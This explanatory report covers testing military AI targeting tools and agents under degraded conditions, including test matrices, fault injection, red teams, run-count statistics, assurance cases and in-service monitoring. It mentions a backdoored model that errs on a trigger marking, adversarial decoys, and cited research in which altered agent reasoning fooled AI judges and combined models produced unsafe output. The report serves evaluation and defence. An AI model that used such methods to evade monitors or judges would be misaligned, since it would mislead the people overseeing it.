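Most of the methods below come from the two 2025 Department of Defense guidebooks, one on AI and one on autonomous systems. The autonomous systems guidebook is for machines that act physically, but many of its methods also suit a targeting tool. The test matrix, the mission score and the comparison with two baselines are a synthesis and appear in neither guidebook. All the cell's results are invented.

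### Twelve runs instead of 72

How the cell copes probably depends on at least four factors. One is the state of the AI, with the four values in the WARP Act's definition. Another is the onset, which can be sudden, gradual or intermittent. The trouble can start in any of three mission phases: search, when the cell looks for launchers; selection, when it ranks them and assigns weapons; and assessment, when it checks what the strikes hit. Finally, the cell may or may not get a warning. That makes

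4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations.

Running every combination once would take 36 working days, at half a day per run. Combinatorial testing, which the AI guidebook lists as a way to cover a large range of conditions, needs far fewer runs. Testers choose runs so that every pair of values, such as "compromised" with "gradual", occurs at least once. The method relies on the assumption that most problems appear under one condition or a combination of two. Covering every pair takes at least 12 runs, because there are 12 pairs of state and onset and each run can include only one.

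| Run | State | Onset | Phase | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unavailable | Sudden | Search | Yes |
| 2 | Unavailable | Gradual | Selection | No |
| 3 | Unavailable | Intermittent | Assessment | Yes |
| 4 | Partially functional | Sudden | Selection | No |
| 5 | Partially functional | Gradual | Assessment | Yes |
| 6 | Partially functional | Intermittent | Search | No |
| 7 | Compromised | Sudden | Assessment | No |
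| 8 | Compromised | Gradual | Search | No |
| 9 | Compromised | Intermittent | Selection | Yes |
| 10 | Under attack | Sudden | Search | Yes |
| 11 | Under attack | Gradual | Selection | Yes |
| 12 | Under attack | Intermittent | Assessment | No |

In run 2, the tool slows down until it is unusable. In run 8, an intruder adds a few false records to the data store every hour. In run 9, a backdoor makes the model err only when a certain roof marking appears, and another headquarters has called to warn that something is wrong with the model. In run 11, enemy jammers cover more of the area each hour, and the display shows this.

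Testers should build the matrix late in planning, because a team that starts with it is likely to vary whatever is easiest to change. The autonomy guidebook puts it seventh of eight steps, after testers have asked what commanders worry about, broken the mission into parts, listed the inputs and outputs that matter, and worked out what their resources allow.

The 12 runs cover all 53 pairs but only 47 of the 102 possible combinations of three values. Suppose the cell fails only when a compromise develops gradually during selection, because everyone is busiest then and each change is too small to notice. Each pair of these values appears in a different run, and no run combines all three, so the test would miss the failure. Covering every combination of three values would take 36 runs, half of the full set.

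The design also has no repeats, so if run 8 goes badly, the cause may be the false records or a tired analyst. The cell will also improve with practice, so testers should put the runs in random order and hide the launchers in new places each time.

Twelve runs are also far too few to test the model itself. According to the AI guidebook, AI may need more closely spaced test points, over a wider range of conditions, than the usual efficient designs provide. Software can run those tests on stored video, varying dust, camera height and camouflage in small steps. The 12 runs are for finding out what the people do, which tests on stored video can't show.

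### What to measure

The table defines five measures and applies them to an invented version of run 8, in which the first false record enters the data store at 09:00.

| Measure | Definition | Result in run 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the start of the fault until somebody in the cell reports a suspicion | 70 minutes (10:10) |
| Time to switch | From that report until the fallback produces usable targets | 30 minutes (10:40) |
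| Wrongful engagements | Simulated strikes on anything that is not a valid target | 1 |
| Time to recover | From the return of a clean tool until the cell works at its normal rate | 90 minutes (12:00 to 13:30) |
| False switch-offs | Times the cell gives up a tool that is working properly | None possible in this run |

For a gradual fault, testers need to decide beforehand whether to start timing at the first false record or when the tool first falls below its required standard.

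A degraded-mode test also has to record the runs in which nobody notices the fault. Suppose the cell notices a fault after 20 minutes in one run and 40 in another, but in a third run has not noticed it when the exercise ends after four hours. Averaging only the first two runs gives 30 minutes, which makes the cell look alert and hides the fact that it missed the fault in one of the three runs.

False switch-offs need runs in which nothing is wrong. Without such runs, a cell could get an excellent time to notice by distrusting everything.

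The sixth measure is a mission score out of 100. Each exercise contains 20 launchers, and the cell earns five points for each one it finds, assigns to a weapon in time, and correctly reports as destroyed or intact after the strike. It loses ten points for each wrongful engagement. A cell that completes all three steps for 12 launchers and strikes one civilian truck scores 60 − 10 = 50.

The penalty is a value judgement, and a poor one if taken literally, because a cell could then make up for bombing a school by finding two more launchers. Testers should therefore always report wrongful engagements separately. They might also set a limit on them that no score can offset.

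The autonomy guidebook suggests several measures, including accuracy, response time and how closely the result matches the commander's intent. This report also splits response time into the time taken to notice the problem and the time taken to switch to a fallback, because the remedies differ. A cell that notices late may need a better display, while one that switches late probably needs practice with its fallback.

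The AI guidebook also recommends checking what users know about the tool's limits. It advises testers not to rely only on users' own reports of how well they understand the situation. Testers could, for example, pause an exercise, ask each analyst to mark the launchers on a blank map, and compare the maps with the true positions.

### Two baselines

A score of 50 in the degraded state means little by itself. Testers should compare it with two others. One is the same cell's score when the AI works, say 90. The other is the score of a similar cell that has trained without the tool, say 65. Then

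50 / 90 ≈ 0.56, and 65 − 50 = 15.

The cell keeps 56% of its normal performance, and it does 15 points worse than if it had never had the tool.

Either comparison can mislead if testers use it alone. A second cell with a mediocre tool might score 60 when the tool works and 48 when it fails. It keeps 80% of its performance, compared with 56% for the first cell, because its tool adds little to begin with. Yet it scores lower than the first cell in both conditions.

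The 15-point gap is how much the cell might improve with more training, more people or clearer warnings. To find out which it needs, testers can repeat the degraded runs but tell the cell at once exactly what has failed. If its score rises from 50 to 60, the cell lost ten of the 15 points by noticing the fault late or misjudging it, and probably lost the other five through weaker manual skills. The gap is not a reason to give up the tool, which adds 25 points whenever it works.

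The second baseline is harder to get. The autonomy guidebook recommends human performance as a benchmark for autonomous machines, but cautions that suitable standards may not exist. There may now be few targeting cells that work without software, so a force might have to train one for the purpose. It also has to decide how large that cell should be. A headquarters that had never bought the tool would probably have kept more than 20 people, and a larger cell might score 80. Comparing cells of equal size isolates the tool's effect on people's skills, but comparing them at equal cost would be more useful to whoever pays for both.

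### Making the tool fail on purpose

Fault injection lets testers create each state on demand. They can cause an outage by stopping the program or cutting its link, or leave the tool partially functional by delaying one video feed by 20 minutes. They can create a compromise by adding false records to a copy of the data store, and an attack by putting a wooden decoy in front of the camera.

Where testers inject the fault affects whether the tool's own checks can detect it. The easiest method is to delete some of the boxes just before they reach the screen, which gives testers exact control over how many launchers the tool misses. But the tool's checks would not detect anything, because the model and its inputs are still fine. If testers put dust on the lens instead, they have less control but find out whether the tool warns its users. Run 5, in which the cell gets a warning, should use the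 dust method if the software is supposed to provide that warning.

For the software itself, the autonomy guidebook describes failure path testing, in which testers trace sequences of events that could end in an error. They feed the program invalid inputs, slow its network, use up its memory or break its connection to a database. They then check whether the program gives a clear error message, records the fault, tries again and falls back to a simpler function. Programmers can automate many of these checks and repeat them after every update. According to the guidebook, a complex system has too many failure paths to list, and the tests sometimes raise false alarms.

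If an invented record of a launcher leaked from the exercise into the real data store, a real headquarters might later order a strike on a launcher that does not exist. Testers should use a separate copy of the data store, mark every invented record in a way the cell cannot see, and delete the copy afterwards.

### A red team that adapts

A test with a preset fault shows only how the cell copes with that fault. An enemy whose attack fails will try something else, so part of the programme needs a red team that does the same. The autonomy guidebook recommends repeated rounds of attack, changing the methods as testers learn more about the system.

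Suppose the red team's first decoy fools the model in eight of 20 attempts. Engineers retrain the model, and the same decoy now works only once in 20. If testing stopped there, the testers would report that the problem was solved. But the red team then studies the retrained model and builds a different decoy, which works seven times in 20. Retraining made the first decoy much less effective, but an enemy who can build new decoys is still almost as likely to fool the model.

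Red-teaming has no natural last round, so testers have to limit the red team's resources and report those limits with the result. A commander learns much more from "The red team had a copy of the model, three weeks and four rounds, and its best decoy worked in 35% of attempts" than from "the model resisted attack". Testers should report separately how well a team without a copy did, since an enemy may or may not have captured one.

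The red team should also exploit the cell's habits. It could leave false traces of a break-in to make the analysts switch off an uncompromised tool, or cause a harmless outage every morning until they stop investigating. These trials have to stay out of the 12-run matrix, because the runs can't be compared if the red team changes its attack between them.

The guidebook's main reservation about red teams is that their assumptions about the enemy may be wrong. Red teams from another service or an allied country would at least make different assumptions.

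### Trials without notice

DoD Manual 5000.101 leaves testers free to announce a fault beforehand, but an unannounced trial gives a more realistic time to notice.

The testers could tell the cell that some of its exercises over the next three months will contain faults, without saying which. If they scatter the 12 faulty runs among 36 ordinary training sessions, one session in four will have a fault. The analysts would expect fewer faults in normal work, so they will still be somewhat too alert. The ordinary sessions add little work because the cell would have trained anyway, and the testers can use them to set the first baseline and count false switch-offs. If the cell switches off a working tool in two of the 36, its false switch-off rate is about 6%.

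Keeping trials secret is risky because analysts who have been through several may mistake a real failure for another trial. The exercise controllers therefore need a code word that means "this is real", and at least one person who can stop a run immediately. They should also explain each trial to the cell afterwards, because analysts who think the purpose is to catch them out will probably hide their mistakes.

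Scripts are also limited to the faults that somebody thought of. The AI guidebook advises setting aside resources for free-play testing, in which the people and the software act without a script, and following up anything unexpected. For example, two analysts might start using the tool's ranking as a measure of certainty, which no script would have covered. The guidebook notes that no ready-made measurement exists for such surprises, so observers have to describe what they see.

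### Joining simulation to live exercises

Tests can be live, virtual or constructive. In a live test, real people use real equipment. In a virtual test, real people use simulated equipment, and in a constructive test the people are simulated too. The autonomy guidebook recommends starting mostly with constructive tests and adding virtual and live parts as the system matures.

For the targeting cell, a constructive test might run 10,000 missions overnight with the real recognition software and simulated analysts. Testers use it to find conditions under which results change quickly, a method the guidebook calls boundary search. If the mission score barely changes until a video feed is 12 minutes late and then drops sharply, testers know to try delays of about 12 minutes with real people.

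The tests need real people, because a simulated analyst notices errors only as often as its programmer assumed. In the virtual stage, the actual cell works in its own headquarters on simulated video. Finally, in a few live runs, drones fly over a dusty training range with real trucks and mock launchers.

The live runs also show whether the simulation is accurate. The guidebook advises comparing the spread of results as well as the average. Suppose simulated and live missions both average 60, but the simulated scores run from 55 to 65 and the live ones from 30 to 90. The averages match, but the simulation produced none of the very low scores seen in the live missions. Simulation can also rank threats in the wrong order, as it did with Woo and Lee's roof pattern.

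The AI guidebook is more cautious about simulation than the autonomy guidebook. In February 2025 it said that simulations were not yet ready to test AI under realistic mission conditions, and that those already approved for ordinary systems would probably need new approval. The safest use of simulation is to help choose which live runs to do, and simulated results are a poor reason to cancel any of them.

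### Bringing a compromised tool back

Most exercises end when the fault ends, but after a compromise, some of the hardest work is still to come. The cell has to decide when it can rely on the tool again and which of its earlier targets were wrong.

An exercise could assume that false records entered the data store on 1 March and that the cell discovered them on 20 March. The administrators keep nightly backups for 14 days, so their oldest copy dates from 6 March and already contains the false records. A written plan to restore from backup would look complete until somebody tried it. The administrators have to rebuild the store from its original sources, and the exercise measures how long that takes.

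Next, testers have to check the restored tool. The AI guidebook advises that they may have to revalidate both the data and the model after deliberate changes to the model. After an attack, they should supplement the usual stored pictures with the inputs that exposed the compromise, and variations on them, in case the intruder left a second flaw.

The cell can then take the tool back in stages. The autonomy guidebook recommends certifying autonomous systems task by task, much as people qualify for one job before another. Under that approach, the tool might count vehicles in depots for a day, then mark launchers while analysts also search by hand, and only later propose strikes. Meanwhile, other analysts recheck every target approved since 1 March. The recovery time should include that rechecking, because otherwise a cell could shorten its recovery time by leaving bad targets on the list.

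### What changes for a weapon

Suppose the unit also has an attack drone that searches for launchers and strikes one after its operator approves. The matrix still works, with transit, search and attack as the phases. But the drone must often detect the fault and switch to its fallback itself, and it has seconds rather than minutes to do so. If this takes three seconds, a drone moving at 50 metres per second flies 150 metres. Testers should record the distance as well as the time, because a school may be that close to the target.

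The operator's role determines what else to test. The autonomy guidebook advises concentrating on the display if a person approves each action. If a person only supervises, testers should check whether the drone raises an alarm and whether the supervisor responds properly. If nobody is involved after launch, testers have to check that the drone stays within its commander's orders by itself.

Before flight tests, engineers can look for hazards on paper with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They list the losses they want to avoid, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, and ask how each command could cause harm if it were missing, unwanted, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. For example, an order to abort is useless if it arrives after the drone has released its weapon. Engineers then work out what might lead to each dangerous case.

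The guidebook describes how experts used STPA on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after it had passed the required safety reviews and before its flight tests. They found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some instructions for passing control between the human and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make that transfer safe might not have been safe. This is one case, and it is unclear how many of the issues would have caused an accident. But the analysis needed no flights, and it found problems in the transfer of control, which a degraded-mode test relies on.

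The first flights can use substitute aircraft instead of the real weapon. The guidebook suggests testing the software on a foam hobby plane, then a small drone, then a modified fighter, before putting it in the real weapon. Faults cost little to find on the hobby plane, but it flies too slowly to show what happens at 50 metres per second.

Runtime assurance uses a monitor that takes control when the drone nears a limit. This can make test flights safer, so testers can try more dangerous faults. They have to count each takeover as a failure of the AI, even if the drone returns safely. They should also find out whether the fielded drone will carry the same monitor. If it will not, the safe test results are partly due to equipment that the drone will lack in combat.

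### How many runs are enough

Suppose the cell handles 30 degraded runs without a wrongful engagement. If the true chance of one is p per run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the p for which that chance equals 5%:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.095, or about 10%.

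Thirty runs without a wrongful engagement are therefore still consistent with a rate as high as one in ten. For a large number of runs n, the upper limit on that rate is roughly 3 / n.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The top row applies to the 12-run matrix, which gives each state only three runs. A cell that gets through all three compromised runs without a wrongful engagement might still commit one in most compromised missions. The matrix is therefore good for finding problems but very weak as proof that there are none. A single failure in 30 runs also raises the upper limit on the failure rate substantially, from about 10% to about 15%.

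At two runs a day, 300 runs would occupy one cell for 150 working days. Ten cells could share them and finish in 15, but the result would be an average across cells, which could obscure one bad cell. The tool must also stay the same throughout. If the vendor updates it every month, 300 runs spread over ten months test ten versions, with 30 runs each.

Mission scores need fewer runs than rare failures do. Suppose that scores typically vary by 12 points from run to run. With 12 runs in each group, the difference between two averages would typically be off by

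12 × √(2 / 12) ≈ 5 points,

so a gap of 15 points is very unlikely to be chance. With the three runs for a single state, the typical error is about 10 points, and a 15-point gap could easily be luck. Testers could therefore report the overall gap after 12 runs, and add more runs for any state that looks worrying.

### Cost, safety and delay

The 12 degraded runs take 20 people six days, or 120 person-days. The comparison cell needs another 120 person-days for its runs and, if it has to spend three weeks learning the manual methods, 300 more for training. With that training, the total is 540 person-days, and the second baseline accounts for more than three-quarters of it. If ten similar cells share one comparison cell, the total for each falls to 162 person-days. Testers, red teams and live flights are extra, and the guidebooks give no prices for them.

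Range safety adds to the cost, but some of the usual rules may be stricter than necessary. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argues that the department should adapt its test safety policies because a crash poses different risks to people when nobody is on board. That is reasonable for a drone over an empty range, but less so when people work nearby, as they did when the Navy's drone boats stopped. A sensible rule would depend on who could get hurt if the machine did the worst thing it is physically able to do, whatever its software is supposed to do.

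The strongest argument against a long test is that the cell has to do without a good tool in the meantime. The invented scores allow a rough estimate. If the tool is degraded in 10% of missions, a cell that has it averages

0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86,

against 65 for a cell without it. A one-month delay therefore costs 21 points per mission for a month. Suppose the test leads to better training, which raises the degraded score from 50 to 65. That adds 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 points to the average mission. Over the next 24 months, at the same number of missions a month, it adds up to 36, which is more than the 21 lost. If the tool is degraded in only 5% of missions, the delay costs 23 and the gain is 18, so the test would not pay for itself on mission score.

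The estimate leaves out wrongful engagements, though preventing them may be the best reason to test. It also assumes that the training works fully and that its benefit lasts two years. The benefit of practice in noticing and switching might last that long with occasional refreshers, but a fix to one model is lost when the department replaces that model.

The department can test a tool in stages. The AI guidebook suggests releasing it in phases, to selected users or with limited functions, and continuing to test it afterward. It also recommends testing users again later, because people often become less engaged in their work as AI takes over more of it. A cell that scored 50 in its first month might score 40 a year later with the same tool.

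Speed and testing may also conflict less than they seem. Steckler (2026) warns that cutting the Pentagon's test capacity could endanger soldiers and discourage them from adopting AI, because their use of it will depend on how much they trust it. This is a prediction, and troops sometimes embrace tools that nobody has tested properly. But delaying a good tool by a month to test it does less harm than having it sit unused for a year because troops don't trust it.

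## What test results can and cannot show

Suppose the red team adds false records to the data store in 40 unannounced exercises, and the targeting cell notices within an hour in 37 of them. At 95% confidence, the cell's true rate of noticing this quickly is at least about 82%. The commander wants to know whether the cell would do as well in a war.

An assurance case consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. Here the claim is that the cell will notice, within an hour, at least 80% of enemy attempts to plant false records. The evidence is the 37 successes. The argument is that the exercises were enough like a real attack for a similar rate to hold in combat.

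Now suppose the red team made its false records by copying real ones and changing the coordinates, but left the original time on each copy. The analysts caught nearly all of them by looking for two records with the same time. The count was correct, and the evidence strongly supports the narrower claim that the cell notices copied records with duplicate times. But a real enemy may not make that mistake, so the commander has little reason to expect 80% in combat.

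Running 400 exercises with the same red team would make the figure more precise but would not strengthen the argument. Testing against records forged by a second red team using its own methods, or against forgeries recovered from an enemy, would help more.

Richard and colleagues note that testers collect evidence on a particular system, under particular conditions, at sampled points and with particular measures. The evidence supports a claim about combat only as far as each of these matches combat. A backup autopilot depends mainly on an altimeter and the laws of flight, which are the same in war, so a good result on the test range justifies considerable confidence. An equally good result at spotting false records justifies much less confidence, because success depends on how well an enemy forges them.

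### Eight assumptions behind military testing

Richard and colleagues ask how well this kind of argument holds for AI agents in command and control. They screened 26 documents, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed a dozen experts they found through personal connections. For each practice, they asked what testers must assume about the system under test. This gave them eight assumptions in four groups, and they conclude that agents weaken all eight.

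| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Two unit moves look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to query |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | New tools and agents join after the test |
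| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
| Stability | Evidence stays current until somebody declares a change | Memory changes the agent's behaviour under the same version number |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | A part that works alone is a good guide to how it works in the whole | Its input is now whatever another agent wrote |
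| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | Agents act fast and delegate work to one another |

Lost independence makes a test smaller than it looks. Suppose an agent remembers earlier exercises, so that the results of any two have a correlation of 0.1. For estimating an average, 30 exercises are then worth only

30 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 8 independent ones.

When the objective shifts, a tester who sees only an agent's orders cannot tell whether the agent is working properly. An order to move a drone from one road to another could be a correct response to new intelligence or a misreading of the commander's intent.

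### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues found that the public record does not support broad claims about how a whole system of agents will behave. They propose ten narrower claims instead and assess how far current and emerging methods could support each one.

| Claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The agent is trusted only for a stated role in stated conditions | War is harder to describe in advance than roads and weather |
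| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if its final answer looks acceptable | Reviewing every step is slow and costly |
| Software checks dangerous actions against rules before they happen | A commander's goal is vaguer than a rule that software can check |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | A good average can hide severe failures on some tasks |
| Testers can find what caused a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs show what the agent used, but not which item changed its behaviour |
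| Corrections reach every part of the system that matters in time | Harm can occur before every copy is corrected |
| Testers re-establish confidence in the assembled system, not just its parts | Methods for attacking whole assemblies are immature |
| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Known attacks are only a starting point |
| Testers can trace a failure to its origin and measure how errors spread | Checks between agents miss messages that look correct but are wrong |
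| Testers can detect abilities or goals that emerge only in the group | Nobody has validated the warning thresholds |

They are most hopeful about limiting an agent's role, checking its steps, enforcing rules in software and measuring normal variation, but even these approaches depend on methods that are not yet mature.

A rule might stop an agent from sending any target assignment that a commander has not approved. Engineers can test this rule thoroughly, but the results can't show whether a target identified as a launcher really is one. For degraded modes, engineers also need to test the rule with the link to the commander cut. The agent should then hold the assignment, and the staff will need another way to send urgent ones.

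None of the ten claims covers human supervision. Richard and colleagues explain that testing it requires human-factors methods that their documents did not include. They add that testers must measure how an agent normally performs before they can judge whether operators rely on it too much. This limit is reasonable for a study of machines, but it leaves out what matters most when the AI fails. A system could satisfy all ten claims and the operation could still fail because nobody noticed a bad proposal.

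One suggestion is to record how often operators reject an agent's proposals, and why. The rate alone would be ambiguous, since a 1% rejection rate could mean an excellent agent or a staff that approves proposals without checking them. To help distinguish the two, testers could plant 20 bad proposals among 1,000 in an exercise. Officers who reject 15 of the bad proposals are supervising the agent, while those who reject only two are probably approving without checking.

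### How far the argument goes

The study is a review and included no tests of agents. Its findings about the strain on each assumption are inferences from descriptions of agents and test methods, and most of the literature it used predates the deployment of agents. Secret programmes and informal practice may already fill some of the gaps. The review gives good reasons to expect test results to mislead, but it cannot show how often or by how much.

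It is reasonable to test agents with exercises, but the results warrant less confidence than they would for a human staff. A human staff violates most of the same assumptions, since officers remember earlier exercises, choose their own sources, reinterpret orders and pass on each other's mistakes. Armies have nevertheless judged headquarters by exercises for generations, so a weakened assumption does not make a test worthless. Confidence should be lower for agents because commanders know from long experience how people tend to fail, and because an army can replace a model in every headquarters overnight, which it does not do with its officers.

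An experiment could partly show whether an agent's memory has made its test results out of date. Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the agent as testers approved it, then running a sample of live inputs through both the copy and the agent in use. If the two still behave alike after a month, memory has done little to weaken the original test evidence for that agent. If they differ, the old results may no longer apply, but somebody still has to judge which version is right.

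### What can change after the test

A result can go out of date even if nobody touches the tool. Suppose that no decoy beats a recognition model during its tests, and that each month the enemy has a 10% chance of finding one that does. The chance that the result still holds after six months is

0.9^6 ≈ 0.53, or 53%.

A commander who wants to be at least 80% sure would have to order new tests after two months. If the enemy captured a drone and the monthly chance rose to 30%, even one month would be too long. This calculation is weak because nobody knows the monthly chance, least of all in peacetime. The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024) describes a slower version of the problem, in which the threat planners assumed when they set a programme's requirements no longer matches the one testers use years later.

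After a compromise, administrators may remove every false record from the data store while conclusions drawn from those records remain in the agent's memory. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps a map of ships up to date across watch changes. It passes on its own inferences along with real sightings, without marking which is which. Wiping its memory would remove the false conclusions, but also everything useful it had learned since the test. A recovery exercise should therefore check the agent's memory as well as the data store.

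When a model is updated, testers have to decide which earlier test results still apply. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes updates that leave a component's interface unchanged from those that alter what other components can assume about it. If a faster recognition model's labels and confidence scores mean the same as before, testers may need to repeat only the model's own tests. If an 80% confidence score for "launcher" now means something different, they also have to recheck the ranking and every alarm that uses the score. The paper treats reliable rules for telling these updates apart as a subject for research, which is a problem for a department that wants to field new models within 30 days.

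Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, describes a call for a test system that would assess new models as companies release them. It would simulate poor networks, attack the models automatically, and compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Such a system could help by producing fresh evidence quickly, but someone would still have to argue that its simulated network failures resemble an enemy's jamming.

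Good test results can also mislead when agents work in groups. One agent might plan supplies, another strikes and a third reconnaissance, and each plan might be sound on its own. But if the agents assume different positions for the same brigade, the combined plan fails, and testing each agent alone would not reveal why. An error can also seem more credible each time another agent repeats it.

In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, cited by Richard and colleagues, an attacker got unsafe output from a combination of two models 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The attacker chose how to combine them, so the figure does not predict how often a military system would fail, but it does show that testing models separately can miss risks that arise when they are combined. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*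 (2026) reports that a US Army task force has already "mapped out" a larger group, an entire cyber protection team of agents. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that Agent Network is meant to offer agents through a common network instead of separate tools for each unit. One faulty agent could therefore affect many headquarters.

### Expiry dates for evidence

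One proposed answer is to give test evidence an expiry date. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which changes make a result invalid, which warning signs count, and how much testers must then repeat. Under the framework in *R-BED* (2026), each approval to use a system would have a named authoriser, an expiry date and a list of conditions that end it early. For the targeting tool, those conditions might include a new model version, a captured drone or a move from desert to snow.

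Evidence can also be valid but irrelevant to current conditions. An excellent test result from the desert last week may mean little in snow. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates validity from relevance and adjusts an agent's authority to match the evidence that currently applies. In snow, an agent might keep the authority to count vehicles but lose the authority to propose strikes.

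These proposals for military use are untested, and expiry creates its own problem in war. If a test result expires during a battle and software withdraws the agent's authority, the safeguard has caused an outage. An enemy who knew what makes a result expire could trigger an outage, for instance by faking a break-in. If commanders can override the expiry date, they will probably do so when they are busiest. A better rule would reduce the agent's role in steps that the staff have already practised, and keep enough people on duty to take over the work it loses.

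### Staged fielding and monitoring

Releasing a tool in phases, as the AI guidebook suggests, also limits how much a force risks on an uncertain test result. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, recommend fielding updates in a controlled "beta" form that engineers can quickly reverse. For example, one headquarters might use a new model for a month while 11 others keep the old one. This would expose many ordinary faults, but an enemy may save its best attack until all 12 have switched. Reversing the update also cannot undo actions already taken with it, such as a missile launch.

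Monitoring in service can add evidence after the original test. A monitor might record which sources an agent uses and how often it changes its plans, and warn the staff when the pattern shifts. If the monitor keeps updating its baseline, however, it can miss a slow decline, so Richard and colleagues recommend also comparing the agent with a fixed reference. Monitoring still cannot show whether a strange plan is a mistake or a good response to a strange situation.

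AI may also do the checking. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that AI tools may select, summarise or produce the evidence in an assurance case, and that systems may change too fast for people to keep the case up to date by hand. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but none of its actions, raised false positives from an AI judge by up to 90%. They consider such judges useful for deciding what people should look at first but poorly suited to certifying a system.

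Each of these measures leaves some uncertainty, so they also want a named person or office to be responsible for that uncertainty. That alone would not make the agent safer, but somebody would at least have to decide whether to keep using it.

### Learning in combat

Another response is to field tools early and learn from using them in war. Combat has an advantage over any exercise because the enemy, the weather and the staff's fatigue are real. The Defense Science Board says that forces learn a great deal about a system only after it enters training and operations, and that testing tied to rigid programme milestones will not keep up. Sofia and colleagues cite Ukraine, where changing software quickly can affect battlefield results within months. Schmidt and colleagues report that the US Navy also updated the combat software of its Aegis air-defence system at sea in 2024.

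This view holds best when failures are frequent and visible and do little harm. Suppose a unit launches 100 small drones a day and 30% hit their targets, then an update raises the rate to 40%. If the unit compared the three days before the update with the three days after, a difference that large would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the unit would have measured it against the enemy's actual jammers. A month on a test range might teach the unit less, because the enemy could have changed the jammers by the time the drones returned.

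The Defense Science Board considers existing test methods generally adequate for software that recognises major military equipment, which changes slowly. For devices that counter roadside bombs, where an enemy may adapt within days, it recommends automated tests, with a person reviewing the overall results. Electronic-warfare systems may have to adapt faster than people can react, so the board wants engineers to test the limits on these systems' behaviour before use.

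Schmidt and colleagues warn that a culture of "field it fast and fix it later" invites disaster. They cite the simulator for testing the F-35 fighter in combat conditions too dangerous or costly to create on a range. Its developers abandoned the first design, and the simulator became operational only after manufacturers had built more than 1,000 aircraft. Operational testing then found correctable problems that would have cost less to fix earlier. An advocate of speed could reply that waiting for the simulator would have left pilots without those aircraft for years. Both points are fair, and the case mainly shows that developers need to start work on a difficult test well before the system is ready for it.

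Staff learn much less from combat when failures are rare or hidden. If a targeting tool causes one wrongful strike in every 1,000, and the staff later find out about one in ten of those, it would take an average of 10,000 strikes for them to discover one. In a campaign of 13,000 strikes, about the number of targets that US forces hit in Iran, the tool would cause about 13 wrongful strikes, and the staff would probably know of only one.
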